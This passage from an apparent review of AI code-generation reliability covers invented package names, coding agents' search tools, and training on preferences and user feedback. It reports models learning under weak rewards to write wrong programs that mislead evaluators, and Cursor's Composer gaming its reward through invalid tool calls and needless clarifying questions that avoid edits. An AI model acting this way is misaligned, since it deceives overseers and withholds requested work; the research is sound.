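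Near misses are a similar problem. In the Rust study, 86.48 percent of the invented names that weren't standard-library modules could be turned into a real crate's name by adding, removing or changing at most five characters. A third lacked a hyphen, such as `genericarray` for `generic-array`, though some of these may also be parser errors, since Rust programmers write type names without hyphens. To correct a near miss, a model needs the exact spelling, but a search by topic may return other packages instead.

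Most invented Python package names, however, are not close to real ones. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 13.4 percent were within two edits of a real package name, while 48.6 percent were six or more away. Registries are also now so large, with about 857,000 names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm, that a short invented name will often resemble a real one by chance. Churilov therefore counts only names one edit from a real package name as near misses, which still covers 54 of the 104 shared inventions.

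### Allowing only registered names

Liu and colleagues' PackMonitor prevents a model from writing an unregistered package name after `pip install`. Once the model starts an install command inside a code block, PackMonitor checks each candidate for the next token against 706,618 PyPI names and sets the candidate's probability to zero if no registered name could result. For example, if the only registered names beginning with `prot` were `protobuf` and `protego`, a model that had written `prot` would have to complete one of those two.

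The rate of invented packages fell to zero for all five models, which follows from the design. The more informative result is that answers took 7 to 28 percent longer, adding at most about 0.6 seconds. HumanEval scores did not change, but that was nearly certain in advance because HumanEval exercises don't call for install commands.

PackMonitor's guarantee is narrow because it does not cover import lines or the files in which many projects list their packages. Liu and colleagues also did not test it with coding agents. It requires control over how the model picks each token, which users of a commercial model normally don't have. Most importantly, a registered package may be the wrong one. If no package does what the developer wants, the model cannot make one up, but it may install something unrelated.

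### Malicious packages are registered too

No check against a registry can catch an invented package name once an attacker has published a package under it. PackMonitor would then allow the name, and a search system could retrieve it as a real package. Spracklen and colleagues made this argument in their original study, and it is why they wanted to stop models from inventing names.

Their later method, adaptive unlearning, has a worse form of the same weakness. It uses the registry to decide which names to encourage, so if an attacker registers an invented name before training starts, the training makes the model more likely to recommend it. The researchers advise using a copy of the registry checked for such packages.

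Attackers seem to register invented names only rarely. Churilov followed 2,282 such names for about six months, and people registered 25 of them. At least one of these packages contained malware. Others may be harmless, since security researchers also reserve names to protect them. A list of the 104 shared invented names was accidentally public for most of that time, but people registered only one of them, about the same proportion as for the unpublished names. With so few registrations, the study could have detected only a very large effect of publication.

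Older malware may be at least as big a concern. Churilov found that the models suggested at least 23 package names under which registries had already removed malware. These packages would have passed a check made while the malware was online. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, reports that half of the packages it classed as hallucinations existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Its prompts included bait, so the share may be lower in normal use.

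A company can reduce the risk by giving PackMonitor its own list of approved packages. Developers would then have to wait for approval before using a new package, but strangers could no longer add names to the list.

### Invented functions and parameters

Models also invent function and parameter names. In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied errors in code that six older models wrote for 230 tasks from real Python projects. One model called Python's `datetime.timedelta` with a nonexistent `year` parameter. Another called `generate_default_schema` when the task required the project's function `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`.

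The researchers use "hallucination" very broadly. By their count, 43.5 percent of the cases were conflicts with the task's requirements, such as ignoring a time zone mentioned in the request. Another 31.9 percent were errors about general facts, including how public libraries work, and 24.6 percent were conflicts with the project. Retrieval is best suited to the last two groups. In the largest group, the model often failed to use information that was already in its prompt.

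When Zhang and colleagues used retrieval to add ten snippets of similar code from the same project, pass@1 rose by only 0.87 to 3.05 percentage points, or two to seven more tasks out of 230. The best model, GPT-3.5-turbo, went from 10.40 to 12.61 percent. They present this as a way to reduce hallucinations, but they measured only whether programs passed their tests, so it is unclear how many invented names disappeared. Similar code may also have been a poor choice of material to retrieve, since it lowered scores when Gu and colleagues added it to other project material on the same benchmark.

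Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, define hallucination more narrowly, as output that directly contradicts the request, the surrounding code or a known fact. In one of their examples, the request gives the second term of a number sequence as 3. Setting that term to 1 is a hallucination, but using a later term before calculating it is a logic error. Conflicts with the request were again the most common kind of hallucination in 3,120 samples. In a preliminary experiment, adding relevant knowledge to the prompt reduced knowledge errors. Having the model clarify the requirements or reason step by step helped reduce conflicts with the request.

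The functions in a project also form a finite list, so a system can restrict a model to that list, much as it can with package names. The PackMonitor paper describes an earlier system by Agrawal and colleagues that analyses a project's code while the model is writing and blocks calls to functions that aren't available. This would have blocked `generate_default_schema`, but the model would still have had to choose the right function from the rest.

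## Coding agents that search for their own context

A coding agent is a language model working in a loop with a set of tools. The model issues a command, the surrounding software runs it and adds the output to the prompt, and the model issues the next command. By running the program, the agent can discover that it has called a function that does not exist, which a model writing code in a single pass cannot do. Instead of searching only once before writing, the agent searches, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests, and often searches again for something in the test output.

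A coding agent's main search tool is usually grep, a decades-old command that lists every line containing a given string or pattern. It needs no index and always reads the current files.

### One bug fix in both designs

Suppose a customer of the online shop complains, "I signed up as Ana@Example.com and the password reset can't find me." The shop stores email addresses in lower case and has a function, `canonical`, that converts them. The reset page looks up whatever the customer typed without calling `canonical` first.

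In the one-shot design, the complaint serves as the search query. The retriever returns the reset page, the template for the reset email and the rules for choosing a password, which all share words with the complaint. It misses `canonical`, which shares none. The model guesses the cause correctly and writes `normalize_email(address)`, but the shop has no such function, so the process ends with a broken program.

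An agent might start no better. It searches for "reset", opens the page and writes the same invented call. But it then runs a test with Ana's address, and the program stops with the error `name 'normalize_email' is not defined`. The agent now searches for code that converts text to lower case:

```
$ grep -rn "lower()" shop/
shop/address.py:12:    return text.strip().lower()
```

It opens `address.py`, sees that line 12 belongs to `canonical`, corrects the call and reruns the test, which passes.

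The agent has used the loop to correct a badly worded query and an invented name. It can also open the rest of a file when a chunk ends too early, and avoid an outdated index by using grep, which doesn't need one. But the agent needs a sign that something is wrong. If the shop's unsubscribe page has the same fault and no test covers it, the agent stops when it sees a passing test.

Real agents also stop too early. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on nine bugs in Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines. The agent received each bug report with a search index, the project's files, or both. One bug required changes to two pieces of sorting code, and the agent with only the index fixed one and missed the other. Another required passing an error up to the calling function and making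 that function tolerate it, but in all three set-ups the agent suppressed the error at its source. Nine bugs are too few to rank the set-ups, but better search would probably not have prevented a mistake the agent made in all three. In CodeRAG-Bench, too, GPT-4o repaired less than a third of the SWE-bench Lite faults even with the right files.

*Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared one-shot retrieval with an agent on the narrower task of finding the right files. The scores below are file F1, which is 100 when the answer names exactly the files that the human fix changed and falls with each missing or extra file. Multi-SWE-bench Flash has 300 issues in seven languages other than Python.

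| Method | SWE-bench Lite | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 53.7 | 34.8 |
| One embedding search | 59.7 | 46.8 |
| Agent, first round of searches only | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Agent, up to ten rounds | 67.3 | 53.4 |

The one-shot scores are generous because an oracle picked the right files out of the first ten results. The agent still did better, using a model of only 1.7 billion parameters that the researchers had trained for this task. It averaged only about two searches per issue. It wrote short, specific queries, whereas the one-shot methods searched with the whole issue text, and it opened files to check them before answering.

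### Does an agent need an embedding index?

Embedding search can find code that shares no words with the query, but someone has to build and maintain the index. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an embedding model with BM25, a keyword-ranking method, using 1,265 descriptions of real changes to ten Python projects. When both searched chunks of 1,000 characters, the embedding model scored 0.12 to 0.19 higher on NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1. The lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.13 when BM25 searched whole files, on which it works better.

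The researchers then had a language model read each description and add likely function names, file names and error terms to the query. This put BM25 ahead by 0.05 to 0.08 in all four sets of descriptions, though only the largest lead was statistically significant. The same additions helped the embedding model much less.

Two of their queries show why. BM25 scored 1.00 and the embedding model 0.33 on "simplify_regexp doesn't replace trailing groups", which contains a function name. On "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", which contains only ordinary words, BM25 scored 0 and the embedding model scored 1.00. An agent can turn a query of ordinary words into one that contains code names by reading some code and searching for the names it finds there.

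Xue and colleagues also gave an agent different search tools but kept its language model the same. Over 96 tasks, the share in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about 0.04 between grep, a text index and an embedding index. In a smaller test with three language models, the share ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. A difference of 0.04 is about four tasks, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from an index. The researchers also didn't check whether the edits worked.

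Small models depend more on embeddings. Lasbordes and colleagues trained matching agents with grep alone and with grep plus embedding search. On Multi-SWE-bench Flash, the embedding version led by 17.0 points before training but by only 3.8 afterwards, presumably because training taught the grep version to choose better search terms. After training, the embedding version still used 29 percent fewer tokens and finished 44 percent sooner on a CPU, or 11 percent sooner when the model ran on a GPU. But the grep version was much better at finding the exact function to change, with an F1 of 25.1 against 9.5 on SWE-bench Lite. All the trained models had fewer than two billion parameters, so these gaps may not apply to the much larger models that developers normally use.

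The programming language may matter as well. *SpIDER* (2025) reports that its embedding-based system found more of the right functions than keyword search did in Python, Java and TypeScript, but fewer in JavaScript.

### What the toolmakers report

Makers of coding tools have tested semantic search, their usual name for embedding search, on their own products. The figures in this part come from companies that sell these tools or the databases those tools use.

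In November 2025, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in *Improving agent with semantic search* that agents with both semantic search and grep answered questions about a codebase 12.5 percent more accurately than agents with grep alone. Cursor says the improvement was largest in projects with at least 1,000 files.

The effect on everyday use was much smaller. According to ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025), a summary of the same work, users kept 0.3 percent more of the agent's code overall and 2.6 percent more in large projects. Turning semantic search off led to 2.2 percent more follow-up requests from dissatisfied users. These averages include many requests that needed little searching, so the benefit could be larger for the rest. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that the Copilot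 agent finished tasks in 2 percent less time with semantic search, with no change in quality.

In *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code*, Rogut (2026) tested Anthropic's agent on 50 tasks. The test was done for turbopuffer, which sells the database that Cursor uses for its index. With semantic retrieval, the share of opened files that were relevant rose from 65 to 87 percent. But this set-up also limited the agent to reading 50 lines at a time, and by Rogut's rounded figures, the limit alone raised the share to about 80 percent. The unmodified agent found more of the files it needed because it read more widely.

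Some toolmakers now rely less on these indexes. Rogut cites Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that early versions of Claude Code had a local embedding database, but repeated text search was simpler and worked better. In the Cursor forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a user was told that the agent now relies mainly on grep and reading files, especially with newer models such as Composer 2.5 that are tuned for this. An index still seems worthwhile for speed and for very large projects, but little evidence suggests that it makes the finished code much more reliable.

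### Instruction files

Developers can also write the context themselves. Over 60,000 public projects have an AGENTS.md or similar file, which an agent loads at the start of each session. It typically describes the project's layout, test commands and conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help four coding agents on SWE-bench Lite and on 138 newer tasks from 12 less popular Python projects.

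Files that the agents generated lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the newer tasks. Files written by the projects' developers, available only for the newer tasks, raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Running the agents cost 20 to 23 percent more with generated files and about 19 percent more with the developers' files.

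The agents did follow the instructions. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But they didn't reach the relevant code any sooner, even though most of the instruction files included an overview of the project. An agent can work out a project's layout with a few commands, so an overview adds little. The files written by developers may have done better because developers know things that the code doesn't show.

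The experiment probably understates how much a good context file can help. For the newer tasks, the researchers rewrote vague requests into detailed specifications, which left less for the file to explain. They also scored only whether the tests passed, so a file would get no credit for making an agent follow the team's naming rules. The effect on cost is also unsettled, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which such files made Codex agents more efficient.

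### How small errors add up

Retrieval has a clearer benefit when an agent works with specialist libraries that its model barely knows. *MatClaw* describes an agent that runs simulations of materials by writing Python, and that can search the libraries' source code and documentation as it works. In multiple-choice tests without retrieval, the models got 5 to 30 percent of questions wrong, depending on the category. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the error rates were:

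| Subject of the questions | Without retrieval (%) | With retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| pymatgen, a widely used library | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| The manual for VASP, a physics program | 14.2 | 0.6 |
| jobflow-remote, a little-known library | 23.7 | 2.7 |

Results for the little-known library had the most errors to begin with and improved the most. The type of search hardly mattered. On the VASP questions, the agent answered 99.6 percent correctly with BM25 and 99.0 percent with embeddings, although embeddings ranked the right passage much higher.

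Even a modest error rate matters in a long task. If each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If an agent's error rate per step falls from 10 to 1 percent, a 50-step task goes from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. *MatClaw* uses this argument to explain why its agent needs retrieval.

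But the formula applies only if the agent can't recover from an error. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors, the effective error rate falls to e(1 − r). An agent that makes errors in 10 percent of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them has an effective rate of 1 percent, the same as if retrieval had prevented those errors. With both retrieval and repair, the rate would be 0.1 percent. The multiple-choice scores are only a rough guide to e, because a single step may need several working calls.

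In the five demonstration runs, which took between 8 and 45 steps, the agent repaired the programming errors that stopped its code. In one case, it passed an invalid option to a function, then searched the documentation again and found the right one. The researchers didn't repeat the runs without retrieval, so it isn't clear how many would have failed without it.

Two of the five runs failed without producing an error message. In one, the agent had to train a model of the forces between atoms in a crystal. It trained the model on simulations lasting one picosecond (a trillionth of a second), too short for any copper atom to make the jump the researchers wanted to study. The test data came from equally short simulations, so the measured error was 0.082, below the target of 0.10, and the agent stopped. On the second attempt, the researchers gave the agent a paper describing a suitable method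 and required simulations of at least 20 picoseconds. The error was 0.103 at first because the test data now included the jumps, and the agent kept working until the error fell to 0.098.

Searching the libraries' source code could not have prevented that failure, because the code doesn't specify how long a simulation of this crystal should run. Mistakes like this also go unrepaired, so r is close to zero for them.

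### Training the search by reinforcement

Retrieval and reinforcement learning can be combined by training a model to search. Lasbordes and colleagues did this in two stages. First, they trained a small model to imitate about 13,000 search sessions by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, giving extra weight to the steps that found a relevant file. Then they had the small model attempt each issue 16 times and scored each attempt by comparing the files it named with those the human fix had changed. Training made the higher-scoring attempts at each issue more likely. The table gives file F1 for the version with embedding search.

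| Model | SWE-bench Lite | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 34.5 | 29.4 |
| After imitation | 55.1 | 44.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.0 | 59.1 |

The index and the embedding model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from better queries and better choices among the results. Reinforcement learning added 12 and 9 points to the scores from imitation, and the small model outperformed its teacher on the Python issues.

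With a reward that put more weight on finding every relevant file, the model found 75.8 percent of them on SWE-bench Lite instead of 72.7 percent. But it also listed many more irrelevant files, and its F1 fell to 55.5, almost back to its level after imitation. The study measured only file-finding, so it doesn't show how many more bugs an agent would fix with this help.

### Training on preferences over retrieved code

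An earlier approach changed the retrieved code instead of the search. In *Preference-Guided Refactored Tuning for Retrieval Augmented Code Generation*, Gao, Guan and colleagues (2024) placed a small rewriting model between the retriever and the code generator. They first trained the rewriter to turn retrieved code into the correct program, then used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that helped the generator produce code close to the reference solution.

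The "preference" in the title is a text-similarity score for the second model's output. No person compared or rated any code, so this isn't RLHF.

On ConCode, a set of Java problems, the model CodeGPT matched the reference exactly in 15.9 percent of cases without retrieval, 17.4 percent with retrieved code and 20.2 percent with rewritten code. Nearly all of the gain from rewriting came from the first training stage, and the reinforcement stage added only 0.06 to 0.65 points across three models and two datasets. The rewriter had already learned to write the answer itself, so it probably acted as a second code generator. The evidence is weak by current standards because the models were tiny and the researchers scored only the programs' text without running them. The search library also included the test set, although the low scores suggest that the models weren't simply copying answers.

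Later systems apply preference training to the model that writes the program. *aiXcoder-7B-v2* (2025) describes using DPO to train a model to rely more on code from other files in the project. For each prompt, the preferred answer is the project's real code and the rejected answer is an incorrect completion from the model, so these labels don't come from human reviewers either.

*RAPO-Sol* (2026) combines retrieval with preference training for Solidity, but uses retrieved contracts only during training. The finished model writes contracts without searching, so it needs no index, its prompts are shorter, and a bad search result can't mislead it. But like other fine-tuned models, it can't look up anything new.

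## Human approval as the reward

In the preference training described so far, the labels came from text-similarity scores, package registries or a project's existing code, not from people's opinions of the programs. RLHF in the strict sense relies on people to judge what the model writes, so it can teach only what those people notice. If reviewers approve programs that look right but fail in use, training makes the model write more of them.

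### What developers notice

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured how often developers recognise the better of two programs. They built pairs in which one program was known to be better: 660 pairs differed in correctness, 352 in speed and 207 in security. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the majority decided. The published accuracy scores count a tie as half right. Because the paper also gives the margin that ties account for, it is possible to separate the outcomes (percentages, rounded):

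| What differed | Chose the better program | No clear choice | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 76 | 19 | 6 |
| Speed | 70 | 11 | 20 |
| Security | 23 | 74 | 3 |

Developers seldom preferred a wrong program to a correct one, but comparing such a pair took each of them an average of 6.8 minutes. Three verdicts on a pair of any kind cost about $6 at California's minimum wage. The comparisons were also easier than most real code reviews. The programs came from short exercises, and a person had always written the correct one and a model the wrong one, so differences in style may have revealed which was correct in some pairs.

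On security, the developers rarely chose the vulnerable program, but they saw no difference in about three quarters of the pairs. None reported low confidence. A reward model trained on comparisons like these would learn almost nothing about security.

RLHF adds a second source of error because the reward comes from a model that predicts human verdicts. The best language model in the study scored 68.9 percent on the correctness pairs, compared with 84.9 percent for the developers. That model dates from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. A more lasting concern is that comments in the code can make such judges less accurate. Liu and colleagues trained small models to compare programs, normally with the comments removed. When they left the comments in, one model's accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0 to 59.1 percent and another's from 59.5 to 53.3. Comments don't affect what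 a program does, so a code model trained against a judge like this might earn a higher reward just by writing more reassuring ones.

### Rewarding programs that pass easy tests

Those developers had no time limit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on a reward that imitates the judgments of people in a hurry. They ran one experiment on answering questions about stories and one on programming. The programming experiment used APPS, whose problems have an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all of them.

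The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they looked for a rule to approximate them. In a pilot study, evaluators often checked programs by writing a few tests of their own, about 2.4 per program, with small and simple inputs. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. They counted a test as easier if more of the starting model's programs passed it.

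This rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another, 0.63. The correlation for the full set of tests was lower, at 0.49. Human approval was thus closer to "passes two easy tests" than to "is correct", even though the evaluators were trying to judge correctness.

One of the APPS problems shows how far apart those can be. People queue for a cinema ticket that costs 25 rubles, each holding a single note worth 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money. The program must say whether the clerk can give everyone the right change. A model might write this:

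```python
def can_sell(notes):
    cash = 0
    for note in notes:
        if note - 25 > cash:
            return "NO"
        cash += 25
    return "YES"
```

The program answers correctly for queues of `[25, 50]`, `[50]` and `[25, 100]`, the sort of inputs a busy evaluator would try, so it gets the full reward if the reward is based on two such easy tests. But it tracks only how much money the clerk has, not which notes make it up. For `[25, 50, 50]` it returns "YES", although by the third customer the clerk has only a 50-ruble note and can't give 25 in change.

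Wen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on APPS solutions, then trained it with this reward on 2,165 problems. Ten students with Python experience judged programs the model had written before and after that training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on inputs they chose, and earned the most money for correct verdicts given with full confidence.

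Across 250 problems, the students' approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the trained model's programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed. Their verdicts were wrong 45.7 percent of the time, up from 31.3 percent. On problems where both versions of the model had failed, they approved 47.9 percent of the wrong programs, up from 29.6 percent. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

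Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after the training. The p-value for the increase in their error rates was 0.049, only just under the usual threshold, and ten people is a small sample.

### Why the wrong programs got through

The students' notes and tests suggest why they missed the trained model's errors. In the examples that Wen and colleagues describe, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the student wrote, usually three to five. This happened even when the trained model's program was further from correct. In one case, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 percent of the official tests, but rejected the starting model's program, which passed 58.3 percent.

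The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled branches and loops, so the students relied more on tests and less on following the logic. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. On the cinema problem, the starting model wrote a line that checked the notes of the previous two customers, even for the first person in the queue. The evaluator spotted it at once. The trained model's program was still wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

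In a control run, the researchers rewarded the model only when a program passed every test. Correctness went up, and in a human evaluation on 160 of the 250 problems, the false positive rate (the share of wrong programs that people approved) rose much less than before. The students also became better at matching their confidence to their accuracy. These results point to the weak reward, rather than this kind of training, as the cause.

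But the weak reward also came from tests. No person judged a program during training, and no reward model learned from human judgments. The link to human feedback is based on the similar correlations, and a model that learned from real reviewers could behave differently. For example, reviewers who dislike tangled code would probably mark it down, whereas two easy tests don't penalize it.

### Cut-off prompts

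Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on the study's original code but found serious problems in it. They re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR's blog track in 2026.

The question-answering experiment was the worst affected. The model had to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its answer. But during training, the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. Training could therefore improve little except how convincing the model sounded.

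Chandna and colleagues reran this experiment with one of its two reward models. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it hadn't improved in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on having the full text. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the rerun doesn't show how often people would have believed the wrong answers.

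According to the re-examination, the original researchers replied that they limited the information intentionally, because real evaluators don't have time to read everything either. But the original paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the training as a standard set-up.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. Its code cut prompts at 384 tokens, which removed part of the text for roughly a third of the problems. A model given only part of a problem will have trouble solving it, but it may still pass two easy tests. The code also limited each answer to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues point out that this limit could have encouraged the model to write denser programs that are harder for people to read.

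They didn't rerun the programming experiment. They only checked the starting model, which solved 35 percent of the problems, about the same as in the original study, so nobody has measured how much the cut-offs contributed to the programming result.

If the control run used the same limits, as seems likely, the limits alone can't explain why people approved so many more wrong programs, because changing the reward removed most of the effect. The limits could still have made the effect larger. The experiment therefore supports only a narrow version of its main finding about code, that training can produce wrong programs that get past evaluators when the reward covers only the simple cases those evaluators check. The 18-point increase in the false positive rate is not a reliable estimate for other systems, and the change in readability may partly be a side effect of the token limit. The experiment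 did not test whether ordinary RLHF has the same effect on code.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They distinguish paid annotators, whose verdicts standard RLHF uses, from a product's users, and say that training on user feedback has already caused this problem in production systems. Code editors now train on user feedback.

### Training on accepted suggestions

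Cursor's Tab model suggests a developer's next edit, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so its users make far more decisions about suggestions than any company could pay annotators to make. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company turns those decisions into a reward.

In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

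$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25, so the model does best by making no suggestion when p is lower. The real reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and jumps to other parts of the code.

The training method makes the current model's successful suggestions more likely and its unsuccessful ones less likely, so it needs data from that version. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their responses and trains again, a cycle that took one and a half to two hours. Unlike standard RLHF, this method uses developers' decisions directly, without a reward model.

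The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 in the same situations and developers would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. That makes the editor less distracting, which was Cursor's aim, but most of the improvement seems to come from leaving out unwanted suggestions rather than writing better ones.

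Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Before each release, Cursor tests the new version on its own benchmarks to catch obvious declines. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3 percent.

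Whether an edit stays in the codebase is a better measure than whether someone accepts it, because developers can run the code after accepting it and remove it if it fails. But Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that appeared a week later would probably be too late to affect the reward. Neither post reports whether the accepted or surviving code was more correct.

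Composer also learned to raise its reward without helping the user. It reads files and runs commands by calling tools in a fixed format, and Cursor originally left invalid calls out of the training data. The model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, the model started putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

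The second case follows the same logic as the Tab reward, in which doing nothing is safer than making a suggestion the developer will probably reject. Developers often want no suggestion while they are typing, but a developer who has asked an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught with real users than in a simulation, because people who need to get work done will complain. That is plausible for failures that users can see, and both reported hacks were visible. But when a wrong edit looks right, the user keeps it and it counts as a success in training. Cursor's monitoring could catch the falling number of edits, but persistence rates and complaints would not reveal an increase in bugs that nobody had noticed yet.

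An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that acceptance is a good guide to usefulness. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had 243 programmers, mostly students, work on coding tasks for 35 minutes, either alone or with help from one of seven models. Acceptance rates correlated with how helpful the programmers thought a model was, but not with how much they got done. Scores on test-based benchmarks were a better guide to productivity, although large differences in scores didn't always bring equally large gains in speed.

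### What developers vote for

Several public platforms rank models by their wins in votes where people choose between two models' answers. Developers can also train models on votes like these, so it matters what the votes reflect.

Copilot Arena collects human preferences inside a code editor. It shows two completions at once, and accepting one counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks ten models using 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. It compares this ranking with others on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.62 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chat answers, but between −0.15 and 0.10 with three benchmarks that test whether programs work.

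This could mean that developers choose attractive code over correct code. The median vote came after only seven seconds, far less than the minutes that Liu and colleagues' developers needed. But Chi and colleagues offer another explanation, that developers use completions for different work than benchmarks test. Algorithm problems, which are common in benchmarks, made up only 18 percent of the tasks on Copilot Arena. The models' win rates also differed much more between algorithm problems and website or server code than between Python and other languages. A model that is good at contest problems may be worse at writing ordinary software.

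The ranking also covers too few models to support a firm conclusion. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and even the correlation with Chatbot Arena falls just below that. Even a longer ranking would compare models rather than individual programs, so it couldn't show whether a developer voted for the program that worked.

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared more models and looked for something besides correctness that voters might value. They wrote 30 style instructions that a program can check, such as keeping lines under a certain length or documenting functions in a particular format. They measured how well 31 models followed these instructions and how often the models' code passed tests, then compared both scores with ratings based on over 800,000 coding votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

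A mixture of the instruction-following and test-passing scores matched the voters' ratings better than either score alone. On everyday programming tasks, instruction following was the better single predictor of a model's rating, with a rank correlation more than 0.1 higher, while passing tests was the better predictor on contest problems. The voters hadn't asked for these particular instructions, so the instruction-following score probably reflects a general tendency to do what a prompt says. That is also a form of reliability. If a developer asks for a function that doesn't change the database, a version that does is wrong even if it returns the right customer.

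However, style instructions can make code less correct. When Zhong and colleagues added five style instructions to a prompt, the average pass rate fell by about 6 percent of its original value. When they gave the instructions one at a time and had the model revise its program after each, it followed more of them, but the pass rate on everyday tasks fell by 9 percent. A reward based on votes could therefore favour tidier but slightly less correct programs, particularly if voters don't run them.

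On BigCodeArena, voters can run both programs before choosing. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that this makes the votes more reliable, since people often misjudge code they have only read. They collected 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code ran, but had no comparison group voting on the same programs without running them.

Fifteen language models acting as judges had to predict whether people had preferred the first of two programs, the second or neither. Thirteen of them predicted the votes more accurately when they were also given the results of running the programs, such as error messages and screenshots. GPT-4o, for example, improved from 54.6 to 63.8 percent. The voters were evidently responding to what the programs did and not only to how the code looked. Even the best model was right only 66.2 percent of the time, so a reward model of similar quality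 would pass on a good deal of error to any code model trained with it.

Running the programs helps most when faults are easy to see. Many of BigCodeArena's tasks were web pages, games and diagrams, where a blank screen or a misplaced button is obvious. Wen and colleagues' students could also run programs, but they tried mostly simple inputs and still approved almost half of the wrong programs. If the online shop's customer lookup fails on capital letters, a reviewer who runs it with `ana@example.com` will see the right customer and approve the code.

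## Test results as the reward

A test that looks up `Ana@Example.com` would catch the capitalization bug that the reviewer missed. Test-based training uses such test results as the reward.

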